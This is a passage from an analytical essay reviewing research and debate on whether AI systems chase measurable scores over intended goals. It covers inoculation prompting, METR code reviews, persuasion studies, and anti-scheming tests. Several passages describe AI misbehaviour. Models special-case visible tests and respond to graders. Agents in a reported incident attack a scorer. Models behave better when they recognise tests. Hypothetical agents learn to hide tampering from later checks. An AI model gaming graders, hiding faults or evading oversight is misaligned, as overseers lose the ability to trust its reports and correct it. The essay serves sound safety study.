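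Developers would normally respond to a score that rewards cheating by improving the scoring, but Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the instruction instead. They took examples of programs that cheat by giving the right answer only for the test they can see, and added a request for exactly that kind of program. They trained a model on these examples, then gave it ordinary requests without the addition.

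The method makes sense if training strengthens whatever explanation best fits the examples. A model that cheats could be following instructions or could have a habit of cheating. When asked for a normal program, a model that follows instructions might produce a cheating one only 1 per cent of the time, while a model with the habit might do so 90 per cent of the time. Each cheating example then favours the habit by 90 to 1. When asked to cheat, the first model might do so 80 per cent of the time and the second still 90 per cent, so each example favours the habit by only 1.125 to 1. After ten examples, the odds have shifted towards the habit by a factor of about 3 if the requests were for cheating, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹ if they were for normal programs.

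Wichers and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters entirely on cheating solutions to programming problems. When the training prompts included a request to cheat, the model afterwards cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it solved more problems than before training, probably because it still learned from the cheating programs how to write proper code and answer requests. Added instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

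They got similar results in three other settings. One model had learned from restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. Another had learned from examples in which it agreed with users who were always right, and it then agreed with users who were wrong. The third had learned to write persuasive but abusive replies on a debating forum. Requests that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, as the calculation above suggests. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, except in one model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers could not use this rule to choose a request for that model.

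These models' behavior ended up closer to what their developers wanted than the training examples were. This supports Ngo's argument that a system's motives depend on the instructions it sees during training, not only on which answers training encourages. But the models were small and learned by imitating fixed answers, without reinforcement learning. An agent that searches for its own ways to score well could find a trick nobody had thought to request.

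The wording also matters. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that the unwanted behaviour can return. The researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways as well, and added an instruction to prevent this. The misbehaviour largely disappeared under ordinary conditions, but came back when the model was told at the start of a conversation that it writes secure code.

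*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) warns that harmless prompts that resemble the training instruction can bring out such behaviour even when standard tests suggest it is gone. It proposes finding the few clean examples in the data and training on those with ordinary prompts, while keeping the rest so the model can still learn from them. A payroll agent trained with the original method might handle every normal request honestly, but cheat when a manager mentions that the program only needs to work for the 20 employees in one office.

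### Mistakes without a steady aim

Long tasks might go wrong without the system pursuing any goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's incoherence.

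Suppose two coding agents each write a program that has to pass ten tests, and each agent passes nine on every attempt. The first agent always fails the same test. Its average error is 0.1 per test, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second fails a different test at random each time. It has the same average error, but 0.01 comes from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should look more like the first.

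Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were still much more incoherent, although the models did about equally well overall.

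Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions their errors also became more coherent, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

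Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. This fits Edelman's view that a system is more likely to follow many rules of thumb than one hidden objective. It also poses a difficulty for Christiano's argument, because a system that scores well throughout training for the sake of a hidden goal has to pursue that goal quite reliably.

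But the experiments could not detect rating-seeking. The researchers believe their tasks rewarded what they meant to reward, and the programming tests defined success as passing, so a payroll agent that passed by writing the expected answers into its program would count as making no error. The researchers split bias into a model's failure to pursue the goal it was trained on and the difference between that goal and the one developers wanted. The researchers worry that when developers score the wrong thing, this difference will become the main source of error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

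Variance can also fall. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E, so averaging nine answers from the erratic coding agent would reduce its average error from 0.1 to 0.02. Nobody can average nine attempts at the same police reform, but an agent can check its work as it goes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident made many mistakes and wasted much effort on duplicate work, yet as a group they kept working towards the scorer for days.

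### How the predictions have fared

Ngo's weakest prediction was that a system might have no concept of reward for most of its training. Models now reason about graders without being prompted, and the versions of o3 became more responsive to graders as reinforcement learning continued. If early training did give o3 the obedient motives that Ngo hoped for, further training reduced their influence on its behaviour, at least before safety training.

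He was more successful in arguing that systems would not settle on narrow goals such as reducing reported crime. The models that Højmark and colleagues tested used comprehensions or loops depending on which they believed the grader preferred. A police system that behaved this way would reduce reports if it believed its grader counted them, and would try to influence a survey of victims if it believed its grader used the survey.

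The same experiment is evidence against Ngo's claim that a system will not game a measurement it has never trained on. No grader had ever rewarded the models for acting on the preferences described in the invented documents, but reading about those preferences was enough to change the models' behaviour. A model could likewise read about a victim survey it had never trained on.

The growing grader gap in o3 is close to what Christiano expected from training in many simulated environments with different reward signals. The Hugging Face agents also support Cotra's prediction that models would knowingly go against people's wishes for a score, since many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. Her prediction that models would always look safe does not fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated openly enough for METR to count its attempts.

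The evidence so far does not test Christiano's argument about hidden long-term goals, so his figure of 25 per cent is still a guess. A system would respond to graders whether it scored well to serve a distant goal or cared only about its current score.

No study has yet shown whether rating-seeking carries over from quick feedback to slow feedback either. The Hugging Face agents pursued a score for days, but they expected it at the end of the test. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. Some invented documents would describe a grader that scores a program within the hour, and others a grader that waits a year to see how easily other programmers can maintain it. If a model trained only on quick scores responded as strongly to the slow grader as to the quick one, its rating-seeking would have carried over to slow feedback.

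## Whether hard-to-measure work suffers, and whether later checks correct it

A system that doesn't care about ratings could still favour measurable goals just by being better at them. Suppose an AI adviser sincerely wants to help Bob decide how to vote. It was trained on a million conversations and scored on whether people changed their minds. It had no practice at helping people understand a choice, because nobody had a way to score that. It would be very good at winning Bob over if Alice's campaign asked it to, but not much use to Bob if he asked for help deciding.

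The adviser is biased in what it does well, whereas a rating-seeking system has biased goals. Ngo's hope that systems will learn to follow instructions concerns only their goals, but even a perfectly obedient system would do more for people who want something measurable. Christiano's argument about society can hold with either bias. He told Ngo he was predicting a change in how much easier measurable goals are to pursue, and people can give such goals to systems that have no preference for them.

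The two biases can look the same from outside, because Bob gets poor advice either way. Unlike an incompetent system, though, a capable but indifferent one should improve when it believes that its grader cares about Bob's understanding, much as o3 changed its behaviour in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues.

Difficulty is another possible explanation, since people also find it harder to help Bob than to persuade him. To show that measurement is the cause, researchers would need to compare tasks that are equally hard for people but differ in how easily anyone can check them. The available studies instead apply an easy measure and a more demanding one to the same work.

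### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, 38 per cent of the time. But when METR's staff read 15 of the attempts, they judged that none could be added to the project without changes. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four that had passed the tests.

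| Fault | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the main function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, though the numbers are small. METR suggested an explanation similar to Christiano's, that developers increasingly train models using scores a program can calculate, so models may improve most at what those scores measure.

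Difficulty is a poor explanation here, since documenting a function is usually easier than writing it. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain formatting either, because a program can check it in seconds. It may matter what developers happened to score, rather than what they could have scored. They could easily correct such a bias for formatting, but it would be much harder to score whether documentation will help a stranger who reads it in two years.

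METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 attempts by five models at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, but approved only 68 per cent, so METR adjusted the models' scores for this strictness. For example, a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would receive an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

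Even after this adjustment, the approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not solve the original problem.

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Models can therefore get better at something these tests don't measure, whether because their developers found another way to score it or because it came with greater general ability.

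METR does not claim the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while human developers usually revise their work, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. Some of the gap could therefore reflect what people asked for rather than a bias in the agents' competence or goals.

Christiano predicted that the gap between test scores and approval would widen, but the evidence for this is weak. Approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap appeared to narrow.

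### More code, but few more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that complete whole tasks on their own. The increase in output was very large at the start of the production process but modest at the end.

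| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who judged programmers by lines of code would think they had become 17 times as productive. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases to the people who still review, test and release the code. The gap is not between measurable and unmeasurable work, because releases are as easy to count as commits.

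Their explanation uses a standard model of production, in which output Y depends on the code X arriving from an earlier stage and the human effort H at the next one. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1 and X doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. If X becomes 17.3 times as large, output rises by 26 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. This example simplifies by assuming equal weights and a single stage, but it illustrates how a shortage of reviewers can limit output even if the code is good.

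Comparing the 180 per cent rise in commits with the 30 per cent rise in releases somewhat exaggerates the gap. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because such agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent.

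The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The data are also weak evidence of whether users are better off, since someone may download an app that wastes their time.

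### Research without a score

Agents have beaten human experts at some kinds of AI research, such as making a small language model train faster, where a program can score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that were not yet published, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

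The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious aims. They spent less than half the money and stopped with hours left, although their papers did not meet their own standard.

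The agents had a quick signal of quality because they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. Over dozens of rounds, these AI reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, but they continued with unpromising lines of research. They also ignored strict limits on the paper's length, which are easy to check from the page count. The lack of a score cannot directly explain these failures, but it may explain why the agents lacked skill at choosing hypotheses. If developers cannot score a model's choice of hypothesis, they cannot easily give it practice at choosing.

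The difficulty of the questions is also a plausible explanation, because the original researchers had spent months on each one. To separate the explanations, developers could train one model on many open-ended projects graded by experts, give another the same amount of training on automatically scored tasks, and compare the two on new questions. If the first model did much better, the missing scores would be at least part of the cause.

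The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, almost all the same failures appeared. They plan further tests with newer models.

### Persuading people and informing them

Christiano's essay first contrasts the goal of persuading people with the goal of helping them find out what is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion, the measurable goal. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The score was the change in their agreement compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated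 to politics.

The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

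The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI system had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

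This result is a reason not to read the experiment simply as support for Christiano. If the AI systems' lead comes from producing information quickly, the same speed would help an assistant set out the evidence on both sides for Bob. The study gives no evidence that the systems were better at persuading than at informing, because the researchers did not compare them with people at informing. That comparison would need questions with known answers. For instance, AI systems and people could help voters work out whether crime in their city had fallen, and the researchers could count how many voters reached the right answer.

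The researchers' choice of method is closer to what Christiano described. They instructed the systems to provide information because earlier experiments had found that this strategy worked best. Those experiments compared strategies by how much they changed people's minds, so the method was chosen by trial and error with quick feedback.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the earlier work by Hackenburg and another group of researchers, also tested accuracy. It checked more than 466,000 claims made by 19 language models. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Here, improving the persuasion score moved the systems away from helping Bob find the truth, even though none of them needed to want votes for Alice. This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's first example, although people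 had asked these systems to persuade.

### What a costlier check can catch

In most of these comparisons, the measure that took more effort caught the problem. Maintainers noticed bad code that had passed the tests, researchers rejected weak papers, and the app marketplaces showed that more software had not led to more use. This supports Ngo's claim that people can judge deployed systems by much more than the signals they use in training.

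Such checks can also stop a release. If a company's internal tests show that its newest model doesn't reliably stay within its permissions, the company can hold the model back, even if it has strong commercial reasons to release it. But the tests reveal this fault only because the company thought to check for it, and they might miss one that nobody had thought of.

Measures that take a lot of effort are often noisy as well. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the changes written by humans that their own projects had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

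Because reviewers' decisions are noisy, trial and error can get poor work past them. Suppose a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance. A company that submits 20 such papers has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), and can leave out the rejections when it reports its results. This works even if no AI system understands the reviewers or tailors papers to them.

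### When a model recognises the test

A check is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks it is in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, developers will see violations in 2 per cent of all tests. If it later learns to recognise 98 per cent, they will see violations in only 0.2 per cent, a tenfold drop, even though its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

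Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The metagaming that OpenAI observed more recently suggests that the problem persists.

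Some later checks avoid this difficulty because they take place in real use, as when a maintainer reviews a change as part of her normal job or a police system is judged on a year of running a city. If a model behaves well only in tests, its record in use will eventually get worse. But these checks come too late if the first serious violation does lasting harm, and they give little protection against a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it.

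### Failures that nobody looks for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not expect to fix AI systems by building them, seeing what goes wrong and improving the next version. This process corrects only the problems that people notice, and he thought training on human feedback would make problems less visible. When a rater marks an output down for a visible fault, the model can raise its score by either removing the fault or hiding it.

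He also worried about questions that nobody thinks to ask. In one of his examples, someone asks a future AI system to design a cheap fusion power generator. The generator works and passes every test, but nobody asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.

Wentworth thought the obvious solution, having the system suggest which questions to ask, would fail for several reasons. People might not be able to check its answers. They might trust it on unfamiliar subjects even after catching it in errors on familiar ones. A system trained to suggest good questions would learn to suggest ones that people rate highly, which brings back the original problem. And if people followed malicious advice even once, they might lose the chance to correct anything afterwards.

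Ngo objected that Wentworth treated this process as something that either works or fails. He argued that training on human feedback partly fixes a problem and partly hides it, so more research on it could make the difference in moderately difficult cases. Wentworth replied that such cases are rare. He thought that relying on repeated correction to align very capable AI would almost certainly fail, and that where it could succeed, commercial pressure would lead companies to do it without help from alignment researchers.

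Suppose a system has 100 faults, and in each round developers find half of those still visible. Training removes four out of five of the faults they find and teaches the system to hide the fifth. After five rounds, about 78 faults have been removed, 19 are hidden, and three are still visible. Developers would see the count fall from 100 to three. The removed faults support Ngo's view, while the hidden ones support Wentworth's. Which matters more depends on how serious the hidden faults are and whether another method, such as reading the model's internal workings, can reveal them. Nobody has measured these proportions, and they may change as systems become more capable. The argument therefore justifies some caution about a falling count of faults, but not Wentworth's near-certainty.

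### Training on failures found late

Christiano explained in 2022 how later checks could introduce a bias into an AI's goals. If his software-writing agent, which is scored on the first hour after release, fakes a usage figure in that hour, its score goes up and training strengthens the habit.

Some weeks later the developers find out, perhaps by talking to users, noticing that customers have not come back, or realising that the figures must be fake. They label the incident as bad behaviour and add it to the training data. The habit soon disappears, but as with the falsified delivery times in the warehouse, the agent may have learned only to avoid tampering that somebody will later catch.

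Such an agent has to consider what people might discover next month, even though its developers only wanted help with short tasks. It may still be most skilled over short periods, but it now uses that skill to prevent later detection. Each further round of correction, like a longer performance review, removes the failures that people can find and correct, eventually leaving only those they can't correct.

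He compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern. The developers want an agent that does nothing bad, but they train it on whether they eventually noticed something bad.

The same thing could happen without any retraining. In Christiano's example, 95 per cent of systems tamper for short-term gain, and 5 per cent have long-term goals and wait. A company that drops every system it catches will keep the 5 per cent. But the example leaves out honest systems. If 60 systems out of 100 are honest, 35 tamper at once and five wait, dropping the 35 leaves 60 honest systems and five that wait. Detected tampering falls to zero, and the share of systems that wait rises only from 5 to about 8 per cent. The danger therefore depends on how often training produces honest systems, and on whether they can compete with the others for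 high scores.

Christiano's 40 per cent guess was for the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem soon enough to matter, not the chance of an AI takeover. He said that small cases of tampering would probably not be very serious.

Another participant objected that the story assumes people would ignore a danger they already know about. In the participant's view, AI systems would have to hide the tampering almost perfectly for a whole society to miss it, and people would surely notice some of its effects. Competition might push firms to accept the risk, but a firm that used a dishonest system would itself be harmed. The participant compared such a system to a dishonest employee or careless accounting, which companies spend money to avoid, and contrasted it with carbon dioxide emissions, where almost all the harm falls on others.

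One reply compared the temptation to train against known faults with the overuse of antibiotics. If a company's agent commits accounting fraud, training against the known cases makes the fraud stop. The company then has little reason to pay for a deeper investigation, while society as a whole bears the risk that the agent has only become more careful. Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt and annoy firms, and thought this was why they would quickly train away any fault common enough to affect their profits. He expected firms to adopt a technical solution if researchers found a fairly easy one. Otherwise, he expected the firms most willing to take the shortcut to gain an advantage.

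The objection is convincing for faults that customers can see, but less so for faults that affect nobody until much later, because customers can't respond to problems they haven't yet experienced.

Christiano thought that researchers could probably test whether systems had learned to be honest or only to avoid detection. Developers could train a system using two methods of detecting tampering and keep a third out of training. Suppose the first two methods each caught tampering in 5 per cent of tasks before training and almost none afterwards. If the third method's rate also fell from 5 per cent to almost zero, the system would have learned something more general than avoiding the first two. If the rate stayed at 5 per cent, the system would have learned only what those two methods can detect. The test uses Ngo's distinction between the two kinds of measurement, and it would stop working once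 developers began to train on the third method as well.

### Whether institutions correct the bias

Christiano expects competition among organisations that use biased systems to increase the bias, mainly because an organisation holds together better when its goal is easy to measure. Competition might instead limit the bias, even if nobody can fix it.

Suppose two groups of firms start out equally large. If the firms with measurable goals grow by 5 per cent a year and the others by 4 per cent, the first group will own about 62 per cent of the total wealth after 50 years. If AI raises the first group's growth to 10 per cent, its share will be about 94 per cent. The second group will still be about seven times as rich as it was at the start. Christiano can therefore predict that human intentions will lose influence without denying that people will benefit from AI.

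The result could be reversed if, as Ngo points out, metric-chasing firms go bankrupt. If firms in the first group grow by 10 per cent a year but more than about 5.5 per cent of them collapse each year, the group as a whole will grow more slowly than the second. The outcome depends on how soon neglecting a goal causes trouble. A restaurant that lets its food get worse may lose its customers within months, while a police force that suppresses complaints may keep its budget for decades.

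Ngo also doubted that the pressure on institutions would be strong, in the part of his 2021 post that he later withdrew. He wrote that voters pay so little attention to laws that he would be pleased if they started to scrutinise them at all. He also wrote that large technology companies have enough cash to survive inefficient choices, and that growth comes mainly from innovation, which is hard to measure. These observations do not depend on his misreading of Christiano's essay.

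One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's argument said that institutions already correct themselves. Badly run companies lose customers, and badly run cities lose residents. These organisations shrink or disappear, and their members join better ones. Others replied that this depends on organisations being made up of many people with their own goals and similar abilities. An organisation that runs on copies of one AI system might not have that variety.

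A pseudonymous critic called Grue_Slinky questioned in 2019 whether machine learning would widen the gap at all. Grue_Slinky thought people usually try a powerful new method everywhere, notice where it gives foolish answers, and stop using it there. In the late 1940s, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to common sense.

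But Dantzig could see immediately that the diet was absurd. If the algorithm had proposed a pleasant diet that damaged his kidneys after 20 years, he might have followed it. The example is reassuring about goals that are hard to put into a formula but easy to judge from the result, though much less so about goals whose failure appears late or never.

Grue_Slinky also asked why measurability should matter more than other differences, such as the amount of data available. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures, too few for deep learning. One respondent expected machine learning to overcome most such limits in time, and thought the most likely to remain was the difficulty of getting systems to do what people mean rather than what they measure. The respondent also thought Christiano's scenario would arise only once AI ran most of the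 economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, a situation with little historical precedent.

The studies of code and research give some reason to take Grue_Slinky's question seriously. Agents neglected formatting and page limits, which are trivial to check, and human bottlenecks held back releases, which are easy to count. Measurability is one of several things that determine where AI systems do well, and researchers have not yet isolated its effect.
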